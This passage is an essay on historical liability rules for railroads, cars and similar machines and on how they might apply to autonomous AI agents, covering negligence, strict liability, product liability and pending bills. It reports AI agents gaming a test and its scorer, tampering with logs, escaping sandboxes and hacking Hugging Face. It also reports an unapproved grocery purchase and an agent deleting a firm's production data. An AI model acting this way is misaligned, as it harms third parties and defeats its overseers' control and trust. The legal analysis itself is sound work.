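# Historical liability rules for railroads, elevators and cars, and how they fit autonomous AI agents

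## Kinds of liability and who controls an AI agent

Liability rules determine who pays when an activity hurts someone or destroys their property. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, judges and legislators had to make or change many of these rules for new machines, including locomotives that threw sparks into fields, elevators that fell, and cars that their owners had lent out. Sometimes the owner, operator or maker paid, but often the victim bore the loss. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, without a person approving each step.

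Liability can be hard to assign even when the harm is trivial. In February 2025 Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts that OpenAI had designed a safeguard against unapproved purchases, but it failed. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. A court could find reasons to blame either OpenAI or Fowler.

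Disputes like this involve up to three parties. The developer trains the model that the agent runs on. The deployer, a business or person, puts the agent to work and sets its task, permissions and supervision. The user gives the agent instructions, and in a household the user and the deployer may be the same person. Whoever pays for the harm has some reason to improve the agent's alignment, though how strong a reason depends on the liability rule. Alignment here means how far the agent does what its developer and deployer legitimately intend, including staying within limits they would have set.

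### Who pays after a car accident

A tort is an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm, and tort law provides the rules for remedying that harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) identifies at least three purposes of tort law: to compensate victims, to deter harmful conduct and to punish it. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case.

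Suppose a bakery's driver, delivering bread in the bakery's van, hits a cyclist and leaves her with $100,000 in medical bills. The ordinary rule for such accidents is negligence, which means liability only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The cyclist must prove that the driver owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury of a kind courts compensate. Usually the injury must also be one the driver could reasonably have anticipated. She will probably win if he was looking at his phone, but she must pay her own bills if he was driving carefully and the van slid on ice he could not have seen.

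Courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue. This limit matters more for software than for vans. Several of the early AI incidents that Haykel collects, including the one involving eggs, cost people money but injured nobody.

Few delivery drivers can pay $100,000, so the cyclist will also seek damages from the bakery. Vicarious liability is one party's liability for another's wrong. Its best-known form is respondeat superior, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. The bakery is liable even if it trained and supervised the driver well, but ordinarily not if he had taken the van on a private outing. The cyclist must still show that the driver was at fault, which is difficult when the driver is software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says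 that an AI agent "can owe nothing", and without a duty it cannot commit a breach for which the deployer would be liable. The paper proposes placing the duty on another party, possibly the deployer.

Strict liability is liability for harm caused, however much care the liable party took, so the cyclist recovers damages even in the case of the invisible ice. The rule has to specify who pays, and legislatures have differed over whether that should be the driver, the owner or someone else.

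Suppose the brakes failed because of a factory mistake. Product liability lets the cyclist sue the van's manufacturer or seller even though she never bought anything from them, because it covers third parties as well as buyers (Congressional Research Service, *Products Liability*). She has to prove that a commercial seller sold the van in a defective condition and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. However, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) points out that when the complaint concerns the design of every unit, or a missing warning, US courts ask whether a safer design or a warning was available at reasonable cost. This is effectively a negligence test, and complaints about an AI model would mostly face it, because copies of the same model share the same flaws.

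The cyclist's own fault can also reduce or rule out an award. By Haykel's tally, four US states and the District of Columbia deny any payment to a victim who was even one percent at fault. Twelve states reduce the award in proportion to the victim's share of fault, and 33 do the same but deny payment entirely once that share reaches half or, in some states, exceeds it. Haykel expects developers to argue that users brought the harm on themselves, and they would cite facts like Fowler's login.

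### Does the party who can prevent the harm bear its cost?

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by whether the party who can cheaply prevent harm has to pay for it. The best-known version of this test came from a judge in a case about a sunken barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 the barge broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted its lines. It struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left twenty-one hours earlier.

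In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner of a barge that broke away and sank was partly to blame. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand thought it fair to require an attendant during working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and barges were constantly on the move. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

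Shavell, a Harvard law professor, turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory of incentives. In his basic example, an accident costs the victim 100, and the injurer, whose activity causes it, can choose among three levels of care.

| Care taken | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
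| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care has the lowest total cost. Moving up from no care costs 3 and prevents 5 in expected losses, so failing to take that step is negligent under Hand's formula. The next step costs another 3 and prevents only 2. An injurer who faces no liability takes no care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both care and accidents, which is the total in the last column, so moderate care is the cheapest choice. Under negligence, if the court sets the standard at moderate care, the injurer can spend 3 and owe nothing or spend nothing and expect to pay 15. Both rules therefore lead to moderate care, but the remaining expected loss of 10 falls on the injurer under strict liability and on the victim under negligence.

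This equivalence depends on courts having full information. To apply strict liability, a court needs to know only the size of the loss and who caused it. To apply negligence, it must also work out what care the injurer took and what each further precaution would have cost and achieved. Under negligence, injurers therefore have little reason to spend on precautions that leave no evidence. Shavell (2018) gives the example of texting while driving: drivers under a negligence rule may text because they expect nobody will be able to prove it, whereas strictly liable drivers would pay for a crash whether or not anyone could prove they were texting.

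The same difficulty is worse for safety research. A court can hardly judge, years later, whether research a company never did would have been worth its cost. Shavell adds that starting the research may create evidence that an opportunity to improve safety existed, so a company can be legally safer if it never looks. Avoiding research is a real temptation for AI developers, whose most valuable precautions may be experiments nobody has tried.

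Under strict liability, a victim who expects full compensation has less reason to be careful. In Shavell's example where victims can also take precautions, total costs are 11 if both sides take care and 13 if only the injurer does. The usual solution is to reduce or deny compensation to careless victims.

### How much of the activity, and who can afford the harm

Care level is how carefully someone does something, and activity level is how much of it they do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) covers the benefits of an activity as well as its harms, and Shavell's later textbook chapters include a numerical example. A person gains 40 in total from doing something once, 60 from doing it twice, 69 from three times and 71 from four. Each time, proper care costs 3 and still leaves 10 in expected accident losses.

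The third occasion adds 9 in benefit and 13 in cost, so it is not worth having. A strictly liable person stops at two. Under a negligence rule, a person who takes due care owes nothing, so they compare the extra 9 with only the 3 spent on care and have a third. A person with no liability takes no care and has four. The net benefit to society is 34 under strict liability, 30 under negligence and 11 under no liability.

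A deployer's activity level is the number of agents it runs and the number of jobs it gives them. Once a business has met the legal standard of care, liability gives it no reason to ask whether running another agent is worth the risk. Shavell notes that this matters only where considerable danger remains after proper care. For AI agents, the remaining danger will vary by task, and is probably greater for an agent with free access to a company's servers than for one that sorts invoices.

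All of this assumes that the injurer can pay. A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets, or too little insurance, to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because that is all they can lose. In the example with three levels of care, suppose the injurer has assets of 30 and the loss is 100. Under strict liability, the injurer takes no care, because that means an expected payment of 4.5, while moderate care costs 3 plus an expected payment of 3, for a total of 6.

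Negligence works better here. Moderate care still costs 3, but it removes the liability altogether, and 3 is less than 4.5. So a poor injurer may take moderate care under negligence but not under strict liability, although an injurer who is poor enough will ignore both rules. We can't count on such people to insure themselves either, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards losses that the person with $30,000 would never have paid.

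Vicarious liability is one remedy, since it puts a richer party's money at stake. It works best when that party can also watch and direct whoever causes the harm. Shavell gives the example of a large construction firm, which can supervise the small plumbing company it hires. By contrast, a homeowner who hires a national pest-control company has less money than the company and can't judge its work. A corner shop that rents an agent from a large AI company looks much more like the homeowner.

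An AI agent ordinarily owns nothing, and *Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) points out that robots do not respond to threats of legal liability. A careless human driver may drive better for fear that his employer will warn or dismiss him. With an AI agent, the law has to direct any incentives at a person or a company.

### Who controls an AI agent

Which person or company should be liable depends on who can change what the agent does. Control is divided roughly as follows.

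| Party | What it controls | What investing in alignment means for it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing, limits built into the model | Better training, longer testing, research into failures not yet seen |
| Deployer | Choice of model, task, permissions, monitoring, power to stop the agent | A more reliable model, narrower access, people or software to watch the agent |
| User | Often only the instruction | Clearer instructions |

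A deployer usually cannot retrain the model, but it can take other precautions. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI* lists the main measures that Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends to organisations that use agents: choose suitable uses, restrict the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, require human approval at significant points, and test the agent. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) adds gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. These precautions can stop a badly aligned agent from doing much damage, but they don't improve its alignment. A rule that applies only to deployers may therefore produce tighter permissions long before it produces better training.

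It could still produce better training indirectly, if deployers paid more for safer models and developers competed to supply them. That would require buyers to be able to tell which models are safer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 prominent agents, found that most lacked safety evaluations. It also found that control is divided in more complicated ways than a three-way scheme suggests. OpenAI controls both the model behind its ChatGPT Agent and the scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. HubSpot, a business software company, controls the orchestration of its Breeze Agent but may leave the design and configuration to customers. One company can also be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI was when agents it was evaluating broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

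Some writers doubt that anyone controls an AI agent in the sense the law needs. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), responsibility normally follows control, and an AI that makes and carries out its own decisions can break that link. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests instead that a deployer probably does have legal control if it keeps the power to configure, constrain and terminate the agent. The two papers seem to mean different things by "control". Nobody directs the agent from moment to moment, but somebody chose the conditions under which it runs and can stop it. An employer has much the same kind of control over an employee who is out driving, as does a parent who lends a child the car.

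Guerra and colleagues report that when an autopilot causes an accident, US law generally holds the airline liable rather than the manufacturer. One reason is that pilots have a duty to monitor the autopilot and override it if the flight becomes unsafe. Another is that an autopilot that federal regulators have certified is unlikely to carry a risk its manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen. Neither reason applies easily to AI agents. Businesses buy them largely to avoid the need for constant human monitoring, and no regulator certifies them the way aviation authorities certify autopilots.

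The user is in the weakest position to control an agent. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the user of an ordinary chatbot shapes the output through repeated prompts and can fairly be held responsible for the result, as with a word processor. That argument is weaker when a single instruction sets off a long series of actions. Some agents also start other agents, and *Operational Agency* (2026) contends that if a developer's design hides this from the user, the user's failure to step in should not relieve the developer of blame.

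*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, a deployer knows or ought to know that this kind of harm can occur. But more than one party can be responsible for a single failure. In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the candidates for blame include an owner who had not configured access controls and the makers of the agent's software framework, who had given the agent unrestricted power to run commands on a computer.

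Haykel would place more liability on developers, arguing that they control design, training data and safety protocols and can therefore prevent harm at the lowest cost, which makes them what economists call the least-cost avoider. If one party can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10 and another would have to spend 20, only the first should act. But Shavell cautions that this reasoning suits only accidents that either party could prevent alone. Where both should take precautions, a party that bears none of the cost of an accident will not take them. AI agents seem to need precautions from both developers and deployers. Good training does not excuse a deployer who gives an agent far more access than it needs, and tight permissions will not catch every mistake that better training would have prevented.

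### Why liability rules change

The economic test identifies the rule that would work best, but it is a poor guide to the rule a society will adopt. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, a study of American tort law since before the railroads, proposes that new technology changes liability law through four factors: how often it injures people, how severely, how hard victims find it to prove their claims, and how useful people think the technology is. In his account, these factors determine whether a society settles on negligence, strict liability or a no-fault scheme with limited damages.

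Three of the four factors resemble the terms in Hand's formula, applied to a whole economy instead of one barge. Difficulty of proof strengthens the case for rules that do not require victims to show fault. Perceived usefulness weakens it, since courts and legislatures hesitate to burden an industry they regard as progress. Frequency and severity can have either effect, because more and worse injuries strengthen the case for compensation but also increase the amount the industry would have to pay.

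Some scholars doubt that technology drives the change. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Gifford quotes, prefers to say that people carry their social struggles over a new technology into existing law. The historians Morton Horwitz and Lawrence Friedman interpret the nineteenth-century turn to negligence as shifting losses from industry onto workers and other victims. Gifford thinks technology mattered more than class, but concedes that weighing the four factors is "inherently a political choice".

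That concession makes the model much less predictive. By his own account, mid-nineteenth-century courts protected railroads even though injuries were frequent and claims were hard to prove, and a few decades later the same two factors helped bring in no-fault compensation for workers. The factors are more useful as a list of what people argued about than as a way to predict who would win.

A rule that survived those arguments may still suit AI agents badly. Four questions help identify which rules might carry over. Whom does the rule make liable? What must the victim prove, and could an outsider prove it about an AI agent? Can the liable party change the agent's behaviour by retraining it, restricting it or switching it off? Can that party pay the damages?

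## The Hugging Face break-in and the limits of present law

It is still unclear what OpenAI owes for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and to whom, even though this should be one of the easier cases for liability law. OpenAI trained the agents that broke in, set their task and ran them in its own research environment, so there is no separate deployer to share the blame. It can also afford to pay for the harm.

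### What the agents did

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had put them in separate sandboxes, computing environments designed to isolate software from the outside world. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had started communicating through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

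About 700 of the agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files to coordinate it, according to a summary of METR's findings by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. It said they had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press reporter Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

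Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to break in. The agents were pursuing a good score by means OpenAI would have forbidden, so the break-in was a failure of alignment as well as security.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

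The first of the suit's two main claims is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. California's Civil Code defines this as a nuisance that affects a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. Blocked roads and polluted water are traditional examples. Bonta argues that careless testing endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. This theory suits a regulator because it concerns a continuing danger, so the state need not add up the losses of particular victims. OpenAI could reply that separate incidents, each followed by repairs, are not a continuing condition like a polluted river.

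The other claim is that OpenAI deceived the public. The company had said that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold the models. Bonta says these statements were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. This claim may be easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's promises with its records. But it gives companies a weaker incentive to make their agents safer than liability for the attack would, because they can also avoid a deception claim by promising less.

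The remedies named in the complaint's title include abatement, which means removing the danger, and an injunction, which would order OpenAI to change how it works. Boone reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. It is not obvious how a court would calculate those profits, since a test that goes wrong brings in no money directly. The state's unfair-competition law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who received one, as a violation.

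OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct misaligned behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports his complaint that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Showing that other labs have the same problem would not be a complete defence in a negligence case. In 1932 Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm. Few tugs carried radios, but he reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

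Even a complete victory for California would not compensate Hugging Face for its losses. Penalties go to public treasuries, and an injunction protects people from future attacks. The complaint's title does not list damages among the remedies, and Hugging Face is not a party. The Civil Code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if that person has suffered a special injury beyond the public's. Hugging Face could probably meet that condition, but a website owner who spent a weekend checking whether the agents had got in might not.

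### The hacking statute requires intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, is an obvious place to look for a remedy. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Some of its provisions cover damage that the intruder caused recklessly or unintentionally, but the access itself must still be intentional.

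Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, applies this to the Hugging Face break-in. A person who did what the agents did would almost certainly face charges, and so would a criminal who sent software to do it. But no human at OpenAI directed or suggested the attack. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge."

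At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking any of the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would read like an indictment containing a confession. But the substitution also supplies the missing element of intent, because an employee can form an intention that the law can attribute to the employer. An AI agent is not a legal person, and no court is known to have treated its goals as an intention that its developer shares.

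Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, thinks repetition changes this. In his view, only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents were capable of one. After a second, third or fourth incident, he considers the next hack at least "knowing". His argument seems to support recklessness or negligence better than intent. A car maker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but it doesn't intend those deaths. Similarly, a company may know that some agent will probably attack someone without knowing that a particular agent is inside Hugging Face's servers today.

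The intent requirement also weakens the incentive to monitor agents. If OpenAI's staff had seen the attack and let it continue, prosecutors would have had a much stronger case. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim hurts the company in a nuisance suit but helps it against a hacking charge. Shavell's point about safety research, that a company may be legally safer if it never looks for risks, also applies to supervising agents that are already running.

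Victims can sue under the same Act, but only over a violation of it, so they face the same difficulty as prosecutors. The Act also bars such suits over negligently designed software, and that exclusion might cover much of what a developer does.

### Proving a specific failure of care

Hugging Face could instead sue OpenAI for negligence, which does not require intent. It would have to identify a precaution that OpenAI should have taken and show that the precaution would have prevented the harm. It would also have to overcome courts' reluctance to compensate purely economic losses.

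Bonta's allegations suggest several candidates, of which monitoring is probably the best. A company has plenty of time to notice an attack that lasts two and a half days, and a working alarm costs little compared with the harm that hundreds of attacking agents can do. If the facts are as Bonta describes them, that is a strong case under Hand's formula. A claim about the sandbox would be similar, since an expert could examine the flaws and say whether a competent engineer would have fixed them.

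A claim about training would be much harder to prove. If Hugging Face argued that OpenAI should have trained its models not to cheat on tests, it would need to show that a better method existed at the time, that OpenAI could have used it at reasonable cost, and that agents trained this way would have left Hugging Face alone. Researchers disagree about such questions even with full access to a model. Plaintiffs will therefore tend to sue over alarms and sandboxes, and a company responding to negligence law will spend its money on those. That spending would prevent some attacks, but negligence law would give companies much less reason to invest in alignment.

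Evidence is hard to get even for the simpler claims. METR and Redwood could reconstruct the agents' behaviour because OpenAI gave them transcripts, and METR says the company's willingness to share a broader set greatly improved the report. Bonta says that his office, which had subpoenas, received only a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A private plaintiff can demand documents in a lawsuit, but must first describe the failure well enough to keep a judge from dismissing the case. Hugging Face can draw on outside experts' investigation of a famous incident, while the victim of a smaller one may know only that someone's agent got in.

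### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration is relying on this body of law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to be the White House's AI czar, would both rather rely on the liability law already in force than write new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The White House has also applied some informal pressure. Executives signed a safety commitment the same month that Trump called "morally binding", and on 9 October a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

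The view has some merit, because lawsuits can begin without waiting for Congress and judges have often extended old principles to new machines. Ohm wants new legislation, but he told senators that state tort law could make AI companies answerable in civil courts. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he praised the common law as adaptable enough for "new and complex situations". He also thought the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices.

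The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has refused to treat agents as independent actors, which denies companies the excuse that the agent did it. California already bars defendants in civil cases from using an AI's autonomy as a defence. But even when a company can't use that defence, the plaintiff must still show that the company was careless, or that some rule makes it liable even if it was careful.

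Read literally, Bessent's statement that creators are liable for whatever they build and generate describes strict liability, which present law mostly doesn't impose on AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill, the CLAIM Act, comes closer to his words because it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill aims to make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

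Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees with Bessent and Sacks. He warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Such a case could clearly arise. For example, a developer might test its model well and a deployer might restrict and monitor it sensibly, but the agent still finds a route into a hospital's records that no reasonable person would have foreseen. The hacking statute does not apply because nobody intended the access. The hospital bears the loss because nobody was careless, so neither negligence nor respondeat superior helps. Not every case would fall into this gap. If Bonta's allegations are true, OpenAI was careless in ordinary ways that negligence law already covers.

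How often that will happen depends on how predictable agents are. Every published incident makes the next one easier to foresee, which helps plaintiffs, but more capable agents may find methods that nobody had thought of, which helps defendants. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds the most serious gaps in the liability of model developers. This fits with how hard it is to prove that a developer trained a model carelessly.

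### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap in the hacking statute. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a press release of 1 October 2026 (Targeted News Service). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the bill's main terms.

| Who | When liable | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
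| Operator of an agent | It knows that the agent will recklessly cause hacking damage or loss | Criminal and civil liability |
| Developer of an agent | It fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Criminal and civil liability |

The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general take action against operators and developers. Murphy wants executives to face possible prison time.

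The developer's standard is close to negligence, since it depends on what safeguards were reasonable and what the company ought to have known. But according to Roll Call, Hawley said before announcing the bill that it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness normally means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, which is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable care. The choice of standard would matter a great deal to a developer that never investigated whether its model could hack.

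Under the bill as 葉 reports it, OpenAI would be in difficulty over Hugging Face. It was running a cybersecurity test, so it can hardly deny knowing that the agents might be able to hack, and the dispute would be over whether its sandbox and monitoring were reasonable. A small business that rents an agent to answer customers' emails would usually face little risk, because it would not know that the agent was likely to attack anyone. The bill therefore puts most of the pressure on developers, who can change the training. It would still be hard to show which safeguards were reasonable, and because the penalty is prison, judges and juries may also hesitate to find that a standard like negligence has been met.

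Compensation for victims is less clear. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so victims of a violation could presumably bring the civil suits that Act already allows. Ohm nevertheless proposed an explicit right for victims to sue developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also recommended strict liability, but only for serious physical injuries or deaths connected with such an incident. Hugging Face suffered neither, so it would still have to show that OpenAI did something wrong.

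Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party. At the September hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Bailey is not sure that rewriting the hacking statute for AI agents would help, because laws like it are supposed to treat all technologies alike.

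### Four companies and one deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a small software firm, which is the live information the business ran on. The deployer, the maker of the coding tool, the developer of the model and the cloud provider were four different companies, and the deployer was also the victim.

A loss of this kind could usually be prevented at several points. The table lists typical precautions and the defences each company might raise. It is not a finding about what happened at PocketOS.

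| Company | Precaution within its power | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Narrow permissions, separate backups | The tool should have asked before deleting anything |
| Tool maker | Human approval for destructive commands | The customer chose the permissions, and the model chose the command |
| Model developer | Training the model to stop when unsure | The model is a general product, and others decided how to connect it |
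| Cloud provider | A delay before deletion becomes final | The command came from a valid account |

The difficulty is that each defence is at least partly reasonable. Suppose each of the four companies could spend 8 on a precaution that would reduce the expected loss by 20, so that all four precautions are worth taking. If the companies split every loss equally, whatever care each had taken, a company that spent 8 would save only 5, and none of them would act. A single company in OpenAI's position would save the full 20. Negligence solves this problem in theory, because a company that omits a worthwhile precaution can be liable for the resulting harm. But a court would have to decide what reasonable care meant for four different businesses, and a small firm might spend more on the lawsuit than it had lost.

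The Hawley-Murphy bill would do little here because it deals with hacking, and a firm that puts an agent to work on its own systems has given it at least some access. Product liability may fit better. The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). However, product liability law has traditionally left purely commercial losses to contract, and software contracts usually limit what the seller owes.

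A deployer that contracts for an agent has some choice. It can compare suppliers, keep its own backups or decide not to use an agent. Hugging Face had no contract governing OpenAI's experiment and no chance to refuse the risk.

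## Railroad fires and strict liability to strangers

A farmer with land beside a nineteenth-century railroad was in much the same position as Hugging Face, because a company he had no dealings with could destroy his property. Steam locomotives burned wood or coal, and the draught that kept the fire hot also blew sparks out of the smokestack onto hay, fences, woodland and roofs. Railroads could fit a spark arrester (a screen or baffle in the smokestack) and clear dry grass from beside the track, but neither precaution stopped every fire.

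### Fires under negligence law

Under negligence law, a farmer got no compensation when a spark escaped a well-kept arrester, because nobody had been careless. Even when somebody had been careless, most of the evidence was in the railroad's workshops and its employees' memories. In *Webb v. Rome, Watertown & Ogdensburgh Railroad* (1872), the New York judge Folger described one company's defense. Its employees testified that all its engines, including the suspected one, had the best devices in practical use for containing fire, and that everything was in good order that day. Folger still thought the jury was entitled to decide whether the railroad had been careless despite this testimony. But a farmer had to pay a lawyer to challenge it, which may not have been worthwhile for one haystack.

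A railroad could escape liability even if it had clearly been careless. On 15 July 1854, an engine set fire to the New York Central's own woodshed in Syracuse. Judge Hunt wrote in *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co.* (1866) that the cause was either careless management or the engine's poor condition. Heat and sparks from the shed set fire to Ryan's house, 130 feet away, and several other houses burned. The trial judge dismissed Ryan's claim, and New York's highest court agreed.

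The court later explained in *Hoffman v. King* (1899) that it had ruled this way because the damage was too remote. A railroad that carelessly drops sparks on a building should expect that building to burn, but Hunt did not think the burning of a second building was a natural and expected result of the first fire. He was also worried about insurance. *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co. 1866* (2017), a student's brief of the case, summarises his argument that a company can insure its own goods but not its neighbours', so it should not have to pay when its neighbours' goods burn.

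New York's courts soon became uneasy about *Ryan*. In *Webb*, Folger wrote that someone whose carelessness starts a fire on his own land is liable if it spreads to the land next door. In 1891 the New York Supreme Court remarked that later decisions had "very gingerly treated" *Ryan*. A farmer beside the track could therefore recover from a careless railroad, while one whose land lay further off had a much weaker claim.

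### The fire statutes

Massachusetts had already adopted a different rule. An 1840 statute made a railroad responsible for any building or other property injured "by fire communicated by a locomotive engine", even if no one had been careless. It also gave the company an insurable interest in property along its route. Insurance law generally requires the buyer of a policy to have a stake in the thing insured, so this provision let the company insure that property and removed the obstacle Hunt would raise 26 years later.

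The leading case on the statute, *Hart v. W. Rail Road* (1847), has facts very close to *Ryan*. Sparks from a Western Railroad engine set fire to a shop, and the fire crossed a street to Luke Hart's house. The railroad argued that the statute covered only buildings on which sparks had landed. Otherwise, it said, a single spark in a town could cost the company an unlimited amount. Chief Justice Shaw took that danger seriously but pointed out that the legislature could have written "directly" and had not. The Western Railroad had to pay without proof of fault. In *Ryan*, the New York Central later paid nothing even though it had been careless.

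Shaw explained the statute as a bargain. Railroads necessarily endanger other people's property, but the law allows them to operate because they are so useful to the public. In return, the companies that use "a somewhat dangerous apparatus" and profit from it must bear the cost of fires. Hart's insurer, the Springfield Mutual Fire Insurance Company, had already paid for the house, and Shaw allowed it to sue the railroad in Hart's name. Landowners could therefore buy insurance without relieving the railroad of the cost.

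When a railroad's lawyers cited *Ryan* in Massachusetts soon after it was decided, the judges noted that New York's rule came from the common law and not from a statute. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had already ruled in 1863 that the state's railroad fire statute covered movable property as well as buildings. The court wanted to compensate victims at the expense of those who profited from the danger. Other states copied the law. In Maine, Judge Tenney quoted an 1842 statute with nearly identical wording in a case about timber that burned almost 300 feet from the line. In *Hooksett v. Concord Railroad* (1859), Eastman said that New Hampshire's version meant the court did not have to consider negligence. The rule lasted there well into the twentieth century, when Lampron quoted it from the state's later code.

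Missouri's 1887 statute covered fires that locomotives caused "directly or indirectly", which ruled out the Western Railroad's argument. In *St. Louis and San Francisco Railway v. Mathews* (1897), the US Supreme Court upheld the statute against the railroad's claims that it took property unconstitutionally and breached the company's charter. Justice Horace Gray reasoned that even the greatest care might not protect people living near the line. He wrote that when neither side is at fault, a legislature may fairly put the loss on the company, which creates the danger for its own profit, rather than on the landowner, who has no control over the engines.

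Prussia had gone further two years before Massachusetts. Its Railway Act of 1838 made railway companies liable for damage arising from transport on the line, including injuries to people and damage to freight. A company could avoid liability only by proving that the victim was at fault or that an unavoidable external accident caused the damage. The dangerous nature of railways did not itself count as such an accident. Germany later extended a similar idea to the keepers of cars.

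| Rule | What the victim had to prove | How the railroad could still avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| New York common law | The railroad was careless and the fire was not too remote | Show reasonable care, or that the fire had spread too far |
| Massachusetts, 1840 | One of its locomotives caused the fire | Blame another source, or perhaps the owner's own fault |
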